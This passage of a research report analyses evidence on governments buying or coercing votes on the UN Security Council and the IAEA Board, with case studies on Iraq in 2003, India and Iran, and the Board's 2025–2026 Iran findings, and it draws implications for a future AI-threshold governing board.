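Countries are not elected to the Council at random. Regional groups put forward candidates, and larger countries such as Brazil and Japan serve more often. Comparing each country with itself over time reduces this problem by controlling for lasting differences between countries. The problem is also smaller because rotation within regions explains much of the timing of membership, and the rule against immediate re-election fixes the date when a member leaves.

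Governments choose how they vote, so something else could explain both their votes and the aid they receive. A new government that wants better relations with Washington, for example, might vote with the United States and receive more aid without either being a condition of the other. When Dreher, Lang and colleagues control for how each country voted in the General Assembly the year before, their results hardly change, but they accept that they cannot rule out such a hidden cause. Their figures are annual, so they do not show whether the money came before or after the vote.

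Security Council votes are poor evidence of vote buying because they are so often unanimous. Diplomats usually know how members will vote before they put a text forward, and they can soften or withdraw a draft that would fail. A member's agreement may therefore mean only that the text had already changed to suit it. In about half of the cases, a member cast no vote against the United States all year, so Dreher, Lang and colleagues count a single disagreement as dissent. By Foncillas and colleagues' count, members who disagreed at least once still sided with the United States in 88% of their votes.

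The hardest objection is that paying a member that agreed does not prove it would otherwise have disagreed. Kuziemko and Werker say they cannot observe how a country would have voted without the money. The United States might be rewarding governments for votes they would have cast anyway, perhaps to keep other members hoping for similar rewards.

Foncillas and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that payments matter. If aid to friends wins votes, the United States should lose some of those votes when Congress makes aid harder to give. From 1946 to 2024, Council members cast about 13 more votes a year against the American position under divided government, and America's friends were among those that voted against it more often. A divided government could lose votes for other reasons, such as seeming less able to keep its promises. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that members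 who agree with the United States get more money, but much weaker evidence that the money makes them agree.

### Harm to the countries that receive it

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argued in 2010 that the extra aid does poor countries more harm than good. According to a summary by the political science site Good Authority, they found that the economies of elected members shrank by 3.5% relative to comparable countries over the two-year term and the two years after it. Members also became less democratic and restricted the press more, and the damage was worst in countries that were not democratic to begin with. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith think leaders use the money to strengthen their own position.

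Bashir and Lim argue in *Misplaced Blame* that aid cannot explain the harm, because the harm remains after controlling for aid. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith replied that loans are another way to bribe members, and that a study controlling only for aid misses those loans.

The amounts give some support to Bashir and Lim. In a country with an economy of $10 billion, a loss of 3.5% is $350 million, while the typical extra American aid is about $32 million over a two-year term. To account for that loss, badly spent aid would have to do damage worth more than ten times its own value. Loans could explain some of the difference, but many would be needed.

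Misum's *Trading Favors?* (2022) summarises a study by Berlin, Desai and Olofsgård that mapped World Bank projects in 134 countries from 1995. Outside Council terms, regions where the leader's ethnic group was dominant got somewhat less than other regions. During Council terms, they got more projects and larger sums than in other years. The benefits of membership went mainly to countries that always voted with the United States. Most of the effect came from the Bank's ordinary lending arm. Its arm for grants and interest-free loans follows stricter rules, which leave shareholders less room to steer the money.

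### Trade as payment, and the American aid cuts

A government can also favor Council members through trade instead of aid. Chen and Wu (2026), in *The Geoeconomics of Imports*, found that about 900 listed American companies imported 16% more from a country when it joined the Council, worth roughly $100 million a year for each new member. They compared new members with countries that had declared their candidacy but never won a seat. The extra imports were mostly goods that the new members were not especially good at producing, which makes an ordinary commercial explanation less likely. Import duties on new members' goods also fell, and American government agencies bought more from these countries. Members whose exports rose more also voted more often with the United States, though Chen and Wu cannot rule out that the trade was a reward for votes already cast.

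Imports rose most for countries at a moderate political distance from the United States, which are the most likely swing members. Dreher, Lang and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in aid and loans and did not find one.

The size of the trade effect is uncertain. Chen and Wu's draft of December 2025 put the increase at about 1.8%, perhaps because it used a different measure. Morck (2026), in *The Geo-economics of Imports*, thinks the study's method probably overstates the statistical significance of its results. He wants to see whether they hold when observations of the same country in different years are treated as correlated.

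Chen and Wu found no such rise in imports by the other four permanent members. Researchers disagree about whether China rewards elected members with aid and investment, according to *Strategies of a Rising Power* (2025).

Morck also asks whether this pattern is now mainly of historical interest. The aid and loan figures in these studies end in 2015 or earlier, and the United States cut its foreign aid in 2025, so they cannot show whether the pattern has survived. Foncillas and colleagues' results suggest that direct aid would be the usual reward since January 2025, when Republicans gained control of both the White House and Congress, but there is now much less aid to give. Those results also include only nine cases of a member voting entirely with a unified Republican government. Lower duties, government contracts and influence over the IMF and the World Bank don't depend on the aid budget,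 so an administration that still wanted votes could use those instead.

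## The failed search for votes on Iraq in 2003

In February and March 2003 the United States and Britain tried and failed to win a Security Council vote against Iraq, although most of the undecided governments depended on the United States for trade, aid or loans. An unusual amount of the lobbying later became public. Diplomats' records of who was undecided and what others said to them can sometimes help show whether a government would have voted differently without the money, which figures on aid and loans cannot show.

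In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in breach of its disarmament obligations and gave it a last chance to comply. On 24 February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution, which consisted almost entirely of a contested finding. Under its main paragraph, quoted by the official British Iraq Inquiry, the Council would decide that Iraq "has failed to take the final opportunity".

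The paragraph did not mention force. But the Iraq Inquiry records that when Mexico asked about the paragraph's legal effect, Britain's UN ambassador, Sir Jeremy Greenstock, suggested replying that the Council need only conclude that Iraq had failed to comply. Authority to use force would then follow from earlier resolutions, so a government that voted for that conclusion would in effect be voting for war.

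The two sides also disagreed about how far the Council should rely on its experts. On 14 March the French president, Jacques Chirac, asked the British prime minister, Tony Blair, whether the weapons inspectors or the Council would decide if Iraq had cooperated. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), Blair insisted that the Council would decide. Chirac agreed, but wanted the Council to base its judgement on the inspectors' report.

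### Five votes from six governments

The draft had four firm supporters: the United States, Britain, Spain and Bulgaria. Analysts expected France, Germany, Russia, China and Syria to vote no or abstain, according to a February 2003 report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. That left six swing members: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. The sponsors needed five of them to reach nine votes, so the draft would fail if two abstained or voted no.

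The sponsors wanted nine votes even though France could veto the draft, because Blair needed the House of Commons to approve British participation in the war. His foreign policy adviser told the White House on 7 March that Britain could probably cope politically with one veto, or even two, but could not join the campaign without nine votes. Three days later, President George W. Bush told Blair that the resolution was "for the benefit of Great Britain".

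The sponsors never agreed on how many votes they had. On 7 March Blair told the Russian president that they would have nine or ten. On 10 March the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, counted seven solid votes and was unsure of Mexico, Chile and Pakistan, so he must have been counting all three African members as supporters. Greenstock, who was lobbying in New York, said he never reported more than four sure votes to London. He told the Iraq Inquiry that each of these six undecided countries had indicated in February that it might support the draft, then backed off when it saw that the others were not following, which suggests that such private assurances are not worth paying for.

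### What the six stood to gain or lose

The best evidence of pressure concerns Chile and Angola. On 22 February Bush discussed the vote with the Spanish prime minister, José María Aznar. The newspaper El País published a Spanish record of their conversation in 2007. *El Pais on Bush, Aznar and Iraq* (Harper's, 2007) quotes Bush in translation as saying that Chile's president, Ricardo Lagos, should know that a free trade agreement was awaiting Senate confirmation and that a "negative attitude" could endanger it. In a longer extract in Salon (2007), Bush also said that Angola's money from the Millennium Account, an American aid programme, could be at risk if its president was "not supportive".

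Bush was speaking to an ally, not to the governments concerned. Heraldo Muñoz, a minister in Lagos's cabinet at the time and later Chile's UN ambassador, called the remarks veiled warnings in Democracy Now!'s *In New Book, Chilean Ambassador to the UN Details Bush Admin’s Pre-War*. But he was citing the same Spanish record, so he does not independently confirm that Chile received the warning before it had to decide. *Book Details U.S. Pressure On Allies Before War* (Lynch, 2008) reports from Muñoz's memoir that Bush also appealed personally to the leaders of all six governments to support the draft.

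Most of the other claims come from the press. Asia Times' *Coercion all in the name of democracy* (2003) lists what several of the six could lose by voting against the United States. Dawn's article is similar and draws on a study by the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank in Washington. Both mostly describe what the United States could do to each country, rather than actual offers or threats. An exception is the military training that the United States had recently offered Guinea, which was fighting rebels backed by Liberia. American officials denied bargaining over votes. Reporters laughed when the White House spokesman rejected the idea that foreign leaders were "buyable".

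| State | Documented American pressure before 14 March | Press reports of what was at stake | Position in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | Bush told Aznar that its aid could be at risk | Loans for its oil industry | Probably leaning towards the sponsors |
| Cameroon | Bush named it to Aznar without specifying a penalty | World Bank and IMF loans, oil sales | Thought a 17 March deadline might be too soon |
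| Chile | Bush told Aznar that its trade agreement could be at risk | Access to the American market | Refused to support the draft as it stood |
| Guinea | Bush appealed personally to its leader, with no known threat | Military training, World Bank and IMF loans | Wanted inspections to continue, though not indefinitely |
| Mexico | Bush named it to Aznar and complained to its president about its UN ambassador | Aid, trade and oil sales | Saw no justification for force |
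| Pakistan | Bush appealed personally to its leader, with no known threat | Aid, loans and subsidised weapons | Thought delay would cost less than war |

Guinea's World Bank funding rose by $145 million and its IMF funding by $5 million in 2001, the year it won its Security Council seat. Dreher and colleagues cite Guinea as an example of a less friendly country that the United States courted through international lenders. The increase came more than a year before the Iraq draft, so it could have bought goodwill at most. Guinea later voted for resolution 1441.

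France lobbied the same governments. Its foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, visited Angola, Cameroon and Guinea around 10 March, and Chirac telephoned Lagos. France also gave Cameroon and Guinea far more aid than the United States did, which their governments must have considered. But there is no record of a French offer or threat that depended on their votes. British intelligence suggested that France was trying to interest the six in tests for Iraq combined with more time for inspections, which would have been a proposal about the question itself rather than a side payment.

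The United States also sought secret information about the six. In January 2003 Katharine Gun, a linguist at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, saw an email asking GCHQ to help bug their delegations. She leaked it to the press and was later charged under the Official Secrets Act. Muñoz told Democracy Now! that diplomats half expect to be spied on, and that in this case the spying "was proven". Such information would help a vote buyer learn which governments are really undecided and how little each would accept. If the operation did go ahead, London and Washington's estimates of support still ranged from four votes to ten.

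### How the draft collapsed

Blair tried to win over Chile and Mexico by changing the text of the resolution. A revised draft of 7 March had given Iraq ten days to show that it was cooperating. Blair now proposed six tests of its cooperation, including the surrender of any remaining anthrax and the release of 30 scientists for interviews abroad. He told Bush that Chile and Mexico would also want a few more days, so that they could point to something they had won. These changes would have helped both governments explain their support to their own voters, and would have required only a delay from the resolution's sponsors.

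Bush would not concede much. Blair warned Lagos that the United States would accept no deadline after 24 March, while Chile and Mexico were considering 45 days. When Bush asked Lagos for his vote on 11 March, Lagos refused. Chile's foreign minister publicly refused to support the draft as it stood but hoped for a compromise, according to MEED's *Debate on second Iraq resolution continues at UN*.

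On 14 March the six met to discuss a Chilean compromise that set Iraq five conditions to meet within three weeks and left the next step to the Council. Lynch describes what followed, again drawing on Muñoz's memoir. Powell and the American ambassador to the UN warned the six governments that Washington saw the initiative as "an unfriendly act". Several diplomats then got calls from their capitals telling them to leave the meeting at once. Lagos announced the proposal anyway, and the United States rejected it within half an hour. That evening Lagos told Blair's office that he would not pursue it unless Blair or Bush wanted him to.

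Greenstock thought a leaked text and Lagos's early announcement had also damaged the compromise. But a Chilean official told the British that the United States had pressed Chile harder to drop the compromise than to support the sponsors' draft. Governments that had resisted weeks of pressure to vote yes yielded within hours when Washington wanted them to stop pursuing the compromise. Leaving a meeting did them little harm at home, whereas a public vote for war could have done them a great deal. A state that wants to block a threshold finding would often be asking for something similarly inconspicuous, such as an abstention.

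On 17 March the sponsors announced they would not put their draft to a vote. Greenstock blamed one unnamed country that had promised a veto in any circumstances. The French ambassador replied that France's opposition was "not a veto when the co-sponsors did not have a majority", which is correct under the Council's rules. Six days earlier, the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, had told Powell that without nine votes they "should go nowhere near the Security Council". A French official had been arguing that a failed vote would mean the Council had refused to authorise force. By avoiding a vote, the sponsors could keep claiming that earlier resolutions were enough.

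Because the draft resolution was never put to a vote, the failure does not appear in the voting data that Dreher and colleagues compiled. If sponsors usually abandon a text when lobbying fails, studies of recorded votes will overstate how well pressure works.

### Why the pressure failed

The think tank's study found that more than 70% of people in most countries opposed American military action, and Asia Times put opposition in Pakistan at almost 100%. The Spanish public was also opposed, but Spain sponsored the draft. Public opinion probably mattered more where leaders had to face voters. Straw thought the three African governments were highly likely to support a resolution, while the elected presidents of Chile and Mexico held out. This fits the finding in the 2004 draft of Kuziemko and Werker's aid study that the less democratic Council members got the largest increases in aid. Pakistan,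 which was under a military ruler, fits less well.

British ministers mostly blamed France. On 10 March Chirac said on television that France would vote no whatever the circumstances. Greenstock said this left the six wondering why they should do something unpopular for a resolution that could not pass. Straw thought that without the statement the support of Chile and Mexico would have been "much more probable". This explanation is a little suspect, because by the next day Straw and Powell had agreed to blame Paris if they had to abandon the vote. Greenstock also recalled that from the beginning he had put the chance of success at between a quarter and a third.

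Still, the French veto probably did make the votes harder to get. In the earlier example of coercive tendering, a government that cannot change the result accepts a small payment for its vote because casting it does the government no harm. In 2003, voting yes was politically damaging. Chile's government would have angered its public by voting yes even if France then vetoed the text, so the veto removed the benefit of a yes vote without preventing the damage.

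The inspectors' reports gave the six a good reason to refuse. On 7 March the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. He also said his team had seen no hard evidence that Iraq had kept the ability to restart its weapons programmes quickly. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said he needed two or three more months. Greenstock later judged that most members would have opposed force at almost any time unless inspectors had found an active chemical or biological weapon. His explanation is perhaps the most convincing, because the undecided governments kept asking for longer inspections.

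Yet hardly anyone thought Iraq had fully complied. UN News reported that even Mexico's foreign minister regretted Iraq's lack of "active, immediate and effective cooperation". If members could have voted on Iraq's conduct without authorising a war, the sponsors might well have won.

The six also protected one another. According to Upside Down World's *Chilean Diplomat’s Book Critiques Washington’s Rush to War*, Lagos told his cabinet that, assuming there was no veto, Chile could not vote yes if Mexico abstained, and could not abstain if Bush really had nine votes, including Mexico's. Governments that wait for each other are hard to buy one at a time, because the first to sell takes all the blame. But the arrangement could also have helped the sponsors. Straw described a plan to win over Lagos first and let him persuade the Mexican president, Vicente Fox.

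The remaining possibility is that the United States offered too little. It reportedly offered Turkey $15 billion in aid and loan guarantees to use its territory for the invasion, but there is no record of a comparable offer to any of the six. Russia may also have had a price. The British ambassador in Moscow wrote on 10 March that the Americans had ignored Russian hints of a "price tag" since 2001. He thought a deal that heavily favoured Russian interests might still have changed Moscow's position, but that the Americans had left it too late.

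The failure suggests that a vote's price rises when a government expects its vote to hurt it politically at home, and rises further under close public scrutiny. It does not show that these votes could not be bought at any price. On 1 March the Associated Press was already reporting "promises of rich rewards and hints of bruising punishment". A sudden loan to any of the six would have looked like a bribe, so the discretion that normally makes the IMF and the World Bank useful would have helped much less. It is impossible to tell from one case how much each of these pressures added to the price, especially since all of them were present at once.

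### Relations with Washington afterwards

Shortly after the invasion, the White House's senior adviser on Latin America told Muñoz that Chile's stance had jeopardised quick ratification of the trade agreement. He said Bush was disappointed with Lagos but "furious with Fox". The Chilean and Mexican ambassadors to the UN both lost their posts. Chile moved Juan Gabriel Valdés to Argentina, and Adolfo Aguilar Zínser had to leave the Mexican government after publicly accusing the United States of treating Mexico as its back yard. Muñoz writes in his book that Washington had pressed for the recall of envoys who resisted it.

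The countries themselves faced fairly minor consequences. The United States signed the trade agreement with Chile in June 2003, later than planned. That year, all six swing members supported resolution 1483 on the administration of occupied Iraq, according to voting records compiled by SIPRI (2016), a Stockholm peace research institute. The occupation was going badly, and the United States soon wanted help from the governments it had threatened, including Chilean support for peacekeeping in Haiti.

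The United States had eight of the nine votes it needed for a resolution pressing Syria to leave Lebanon when Condoleezza Rice telephoned Muñoz, whom she had known since graduate school and who had instructions from Chile to abstain. By Muñoz's account in Lynch, he took the matter to Lagos, who listened to his argument, and Chile cast the ninth vote.

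## Payments and pressure on the nuclear agency's Board

The IAEA's Board of Governors is the closest existing model for a vote on an AI capability threshold, because its members vote on what technical inspectors have reported. There is much less evidence about payments to Board members than to Security Council members, and most of the evidence on the Board concerns pressure rather than money.

### Technical assistance for Board members

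The IAEA runs a small aid programme, technical cooperation, which helps member states use nuclear technology in medicine, farming, water management and energy. It pays for training, expert advice and equipment. A government sends a proposal, agency staff return it with comments, often several times, and the Board gives final approval. Most of the money comes from voluntary contributions, and the United States gave a quarter of these between 2004 and 2012.

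Getmansky (2017), in *Who gets what from international organizations*, used data on 157 countries from 2004 to 2012 to examine whether a seat on the Board brings a country more of this assistance. Getmansky measured each country's distance from the United States by its votes in the UN General Assembly, on a scale from zero (full agreement) to one (the furthest country). For countries at 0.75 or above, serving on the Board raised the chance of receiving assistance the next year by about ten percentage points. Getmansky takes this as support for the theory that donors use aid to win cooperation from governments that would not otherwise give it.

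Board members were no more likely than other countries to receive assistance, and those closest to the United States were about 70 percentage points less likely to receive it when they served. This probably reflects low demand rather than punishment by the agency, since many of these countries are rich, have advanced nuclear industries, often sit on the Board and rarely ask for help. The agency publishes neither requests nor refusals, so researchers cannot distinguish countries that never applied from those it turned down.

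Getmansky dealt with part of this selection problem by leaving out the half of the sample closest to the United States, and the pattern held among the remaining countries. But distant countries may also apply more often while they are on the Board, perhaps because their diplomats get to know the programme better. Nobody could detect that without the records of requests. The main result is also statistically weak, because a pattern this strong would appear by chance about 8% of the time if distance from the United States made no difference to the effect of a seat.

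The results on amounts are weaker still. Among countries that received assistance, a Board seat made no significant difference to the sum once Getmansky controlled for other factors. The exception was designated members, which hold their seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. A designated member as far from the United States as South Africa received an estimated 77% more than a similar country without such a seat, with a margin of error from 21% to 159%. But most designated members are always on the Board, so this estimate largely compares different countries rather than the same country on and off the Board. South Africa could have received more for reasons unrelated to its seat.

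The sums were small in any case, averaging about $403,000 a year for each country. A ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of an average grant is worth about $40,000 a year. Kuziemko and Werker estimated that a typical Security Council member received about $16 million a year in extra American aid, or 400 times as much. A government that cared at all about the Iran question would be unlikely to change its vote for $40,000.

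The link has other possible explanations. The Board approves the projects, so its members may be favoring those in their own countries. Assistance can also reward things other than votes. Countries distant from the United States received more of it after they accepted tougher inspections under the Additional Protocol, an optional extension of the safeguards agreement. The United Arab Emirates, for example, received less than $100,000 a year before it signed the protocol in 2009, $455,700 that year, and between about $397,000 and $707,000 in later years.

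Most importantly, the study measures assistance, not votes. Getmansky gives the example of Syria, which is very far from the United States on the scale and served on the Board in 2005 and 2006. Syria received around $500,000 a year before and during its term, and the Board then approved $1,296,000 and $838,000 for the years that followed. The study does not connect this money with how Syria voted. Syria voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, so if the money was meant to win its support on Iran, it failed.

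Dreher, Lang and colleagues matched aid with votes on the Security Council, but no one has done the same for the Board. Such a study would have little data, because the Board adopted only 12 resolutions on Iran between 2003 and 2012, the early ones unanimously. A researcher may also struggle to find out who abstained, because the Board votes behind closed doors and the press usually learns the result from diplomats who ask to remain anonymous.

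### India and the nuclear deal

India's votes against Iran in 2005 and 2006 are the best-documented case of pressure on a Board member. In July 2005 the United States and India agreed on a deal to open nuclear trade, although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The deal was pending in Congress, where several members warned India to cooperate on Iran. That September India voted for a resolution that found Iran in non-compliance, and in February 2006 it voted to report Iran to the Security Council.

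Most of the details come from *More on Rademaker, India and Iran* (Varadarajan, 2007), an interview with an editor at the Indian newspaper The Hindu. The editor and his interviewer, who had founded a campaign against sanctions on Iran, both strongly opposed India's votes. The interviewer cited a BBC report that in January 2006 the American ambassador, David Mulford, warned India that there would be no nuclear deal unless it voted against Iran. The Indian government summoned Mulford and reprimanded him. His warning came after the first vote, so it could only have influenced the second.

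In September, India voted for a resolution whose two main points its own ambassador disputed. The ambassador told the Board that a finding of non-compliance was "not justified", and that it would not be accurate to call the situation a threat to international peace and security. India said it voted yes so that the Board would have more time to consider the case before it went to the Security Council. Governments hardly ever put on record that they have voted for a finding they believe to be wrong. The statement shows that India's vote did not follow its stated view of the facts, but it does not establish why.

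In February 2007 Stephen Rademaker, a former American assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, spoke to about 20 people at a defence institute in New Delhi. He said he was the first to admit that the votes "were coerced", and that the hearings in Congress had played a decisive part. Varadarajan, who was in the audience, reported the remark. Mulford disowned it. Another former American ambassador, Robert Blackwill, told the Times of India that Rademaker had been misquoted and that nobody could believe India could be coerced. Varadarajan replied that others at the meeting had privately confirmed his account, and that Rademaker had never complained of being misquoted.

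Rademaker was in a position to know, because he had directed policy on Iran's nuclear programme at the time of both votes, although he may not have been among the few officials who negotiated the deal with India. By 2007 he worked for a lobbying firm that the Indian government had hired, so the remark embarrassed his own client. But he also had a reason to exaggerate. In the same talk he urged India to join American sanctions against Iran and give up a planned pipeline for Iranian gas, and an audience that believed pressure had worked before might expect it to work again.

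India may instead have voted for its own reasons. It might have wanted to keep another country in the region from having nuclear weapons, or to be accepted by other states as a responsible nuclear power. Rademaker himself said that Indian attitudes had changed, and pointed to India's willingness to adopt strict export controls. India may have included the doubts in its explanation of vote to limit the damage to relations with Tehran, in which case they are poor evidence of what it believed.

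However, India could have been pursuing "its own interests" under either reading. If it voted yes because it wanted nuclear trade with the United States, it was serving its interests, as any government that sells a vote does. The two readings differ only over how India would have voted if the deal had not been at stake. India's explanation suggests that it would at least have considered abstaining. It abstained on a resolution criticising Iran in June 2022, according to The Tribune, and again in June 2025. These abstentions fit the view that the deal made the difference, but only loosely, because both the resolutions and India's circumstances had changed.

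Whether the deal counts as a side payment is also debatable. Nuclear trade with India had no bearing on whether Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Yet a member of Congress could reasonably say that India's proliferation record mattered in deciding whether to trade with it, and that its vote on Iran was part of that record. Mulford could have said that he was only predicting what Congress would do, but India would have faced much the same choice whether his words were a threat or an accurate prediction.

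Bush spoke of Chile's trade agreement in a similar way in 2003, when it also still needed Congress's approval, but Chile did not give in. One likely reason is that Chile's government was being asked to support an unpopular war, whereas India could present its first vote as a way of gaining time. India also stood to lose access to advanced nuclear technology, which few other countries could offer.

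### The finding against Iran in 2025

The more recent dispute began when inspectors found traces of uranium at undeclared sites in Iran. The IAEA's director general concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places. Iran did not give credible answers, so the agency could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside inspection. On 12 June 2025 the Board decided that Iran's repeated failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance.

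| Date | What the Board did | Yes | No | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| 20 November 2025 | Called for full cooperation and details of Iran's uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 June 2026 | Recalled the finding and demanded access | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

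Russia and China voted no all four times. Burkina Faso joined them in June 2025, and Niger did in the other three votes. Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote in June 2025 because they had not paid their contributions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). In principle, a payer could gain a vote by settling a friendly government's arrears, though there is no sign that anyone did so here.

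The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, although the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) mistakenly dates the finding to June 2026. The third paragraph of that month's resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), begins with "Finds" and declares the non-compliance. The corresponding paragraph of the resolution a year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), begins with "Recalls".

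The correct date shows that the Board waited 15 months after the finding to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council. Article XII of the Statute requires such a report, but in June 2025 the Board left its timing and content for later. The sponsors' statement of September 2026, published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), lists the further meetings at which the Board put off the report or took no step to make it. The sponsors presented the delay as patience, to give Iran time to change course.

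A state that loses the vote on a finding can still try to delay any action on it. Votes for delay are probably cheaper to buy than votes against the finding, because a government can support "more time" without disputing the evidence. If the finding concerned an AI system that kept running in the meantime, a 15-month delay could be worth nearly as much to the system's owner as winning the vote.

### How the majority grew

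Iran was never close to blocking these resolutions. In June 2025, eight governments would have had to switch from yes to no just to tie the vote. Even if all 11 abstainers had voted no, the finding would have passed by 19 votes to 14. A government under pressure from both sides could abstain without changing the result, which may explain the number of abstentions.

The General Conference elects new Board members at its annual meeting in September, so the same 35 governments probably cast the last three votes in the table. If so, at least four of them switched to yes between November 2025 and September 2026. The sponsors may have persuaded or pressured them, but Iran had also given them a reason to switch by keeping inspectors out of every one of its nuclear facilities in the months before the September vote.

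The governments that still abstained may also have had good reasons. A government could accept that Iran had broken its obligations and still not want to side with Israel and the United States, which were bombing it. They had attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, with the Israeli strikes starting the day after the finding, and were at war with Iran again in September 2026. Iran argued that the attacks had made safe access impossible. Its foreign ministry also pointed out that about a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

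The practical stakes of the September vote were also fairly low. Liechtenstein (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, noted that new sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them. A state with a Security Council veto, or a reliable ally that has one, has less reason to pay for votes on a board whose only serious power is to refer cases to the Council.

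### Lobbying by both sides

The sponsors of the September 2026 resolution lobbied for it openly. The United States, Britain, France and Germany asked other members to support it and thanked 13 cosponsors, so up to 17 of the 23 yes votes were public before the vote. The European Union also called on every Board member to vote yes, in a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told state television that the resolution had passed "under political pressure from the US and its allies" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

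Iran had lobbied too. Before an earlier vote, in November 2024, its foreign minister called his counterparts in Algeria, Bangladesh, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Pakistan and South Africa and asked them to block the resolution, according to Iran International's *Iran threatens 'decisive' response against nuclear censure at IAEA* (2024). Seven months later, Burkina Faso voted against the finding of non-compliance and the other five abstained. These votes are weak evidence of how well the calls worked, since Iran would naturally have called the governments most likely to listen.

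The Iranian foreign minister warned that a resolution would weaken cooperation between Iran and the agency, and another official promised an immediate response. Such warnings were credible, since Iran formally cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites after the November 2025 resolution (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Losing access for inspectors bears directly on the question before the Board, so this kind of threat is not a side payment in reverse. A governor might vote no simply to keep the inspectors in the country. A leading AI state could similarly threaten to refuse any further outside tests of its systems if a board voted against it, and the members who cared most about safety might be the most inclined to give way.

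The clearest report of an American financial threat concerns the agency's General Conference rather than the Board. In September 2025 Iran, China, Russia and others proposed a resolution against attacks on nuclear facilities. Western diplomats said the United States had lobbied heavily against it and raised the possibility of cutting funding to the agency if the resolution passed and the agency moved to restrict Israel's rights. Iran withdrew the text at the last minute. Ynet's *Iran pulls resolution banning strikes on nuclear sites after US push* (2025) also quotes the senior American diplomat at the meeting, who said the resolution would have been "overwhelmingly defeated". If he was right, the threat may have made no difference.

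The United States had used its influence over the agency against Iran before. Varadarajan cites a report in the newsletter Nuclear Fuel that the United States stopped the agency in 1983 from helping Iran produce uranium compounds for nuclear fuel. A former American official told the newsletter, "We stopped that in its tracks." The United States wanted to deny Iran the assistance, not to influence a vote.

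Unlike a threat to one government, a threat to cut the agency's budget depends on the overall result, so a member whose vote will not change the result cannot protect itself by switching sides. If every member expects a large majority, each has little reason to change its vote. The threat is more effective when the vote is close, or when members can agree to drop the matter, as several did in 2025 when they asked Iran to put off its resolution. The payer does not have to bargain with each government separately, and it saves money if it carries out the cut. An AI agency that relied on one leading AI state for much of its budget, or for the computers on which it ran its tests, would be exposed to the same pressure.

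## Threats and punishment for voting the wrong way

A threat gives a voter the same incentive as an equal payment, but it costs the sender a different amount. Suppose a state approaches N governments and a share p of them vote as it asks. If it promised each one a benefit that costs it B, the total cost is pNB. If it threatened each one with a punishment that costs it C to carry out, the total cost is (1 − p)NC.

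Suppose a sender targets 40 governments, and rewarding one (B) or punishing one (C) costs $20 million. If 36 give in, keeping the promises costs $720 million, while punishing the four that refused costs $80 million. If only ten give in, the promises cost $200 million and the punishments $600 million. Carrying out a threat therefore costs more as more governments refuse. The sender can save the money by not punishing anyone, but governments will then be less likely to believe its next threat.

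C also depends on the punishment. A country that cuts aid saves money, though it may lose a friend. A country that bans another's ships from its ports raises costs for its own importers.

The sender of a threat can target far more governments than it could afford to pay, because it only needs the means to punish those that hold out. Each government therefore has a reason to watch the others, since it is easy to punish if it refuses alone but fairly safe if a hundred refuse together.

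### Yemen and China in 1990

On 29 November 1990 the Security Council voted 12 to 2 to authorise force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, with Yemen and Cuba against and China abstaining. In the 2004 draft of their aid study, Kuziemko and Werker say that members that supported the war received large increases in aid. Yemen lost its American military aid, and Kuwait's Gulf allies expelled hundreds of thousands of Yemeni workers.

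Yemen's vote could not have changed the result, so punishing Yemen did not help the United States on Iraq. The likely benefit was that other governments would take later threats more seriously.

The expulsions are weaker evidence of punishment for the vote than they seem. Saudi Arabia withdrew the Yemenis' special residence privileges in September, two months before the vote, so it was probably punishing Yemen's whole position on the crisis. The expulsions did Yemen much more harm than the loss of American aid, because so many families depended on wages from the Gulf.

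China had a veto, so the United States needed it at least to abstain. Western governments had held up most World Bank lending to China since the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. China abstained, and within days the Bank approved a new loan, which some accounts put at $140 million and others at $114 million. The payment to China was the end of a punishment, but Western governments had started to relax the restrictions in the summer before the vote, and the loan might have come anyway.

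### The Jerusalem vote of 2017

In December 2017, President Donald Trump recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The United States vetoed a Security Council draft rejecting the move, and the question went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The day before the vote, Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that voted against the United States and said, "We'll save a lot." The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, told other governments that the president had asked her to report which countries voted against the United States.

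Despite the threat, the resolution passed on 21 December by 128 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions and 21 states not voting. The threat may have influenced some of the 56 governments that abstained or stayed away, but many of them had their own reasons to avoid taking sides. Haley later sent reception invitations to all the governments that had not voted yes, so she evidently counted an abstention or an absence as a favour.

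Later changes in American aid did not match how countries had voted. Jordan voted yes, and in February 2018 the United States agreed to raise its aid to about $1.3 billion a year for five years. Egypt also voted yes and remained one of the largest recipients of American military aid. The largest aid cuts connected with the dispute were to the Palestinians, who had no vote. Guatemala and Honduras were among the few countries that voted with the United States, but Trump cut their aid in 2019 in a dispute over migration.

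Carrying out the threat would have meant cutting aid to most recipients, including allies that Washington needed for other purposes. Congress also limits what a president can cut, because it can require a minimum amount of aid for a particular country, as Kuziemko and Werker mention.

### American records of United Nations votes

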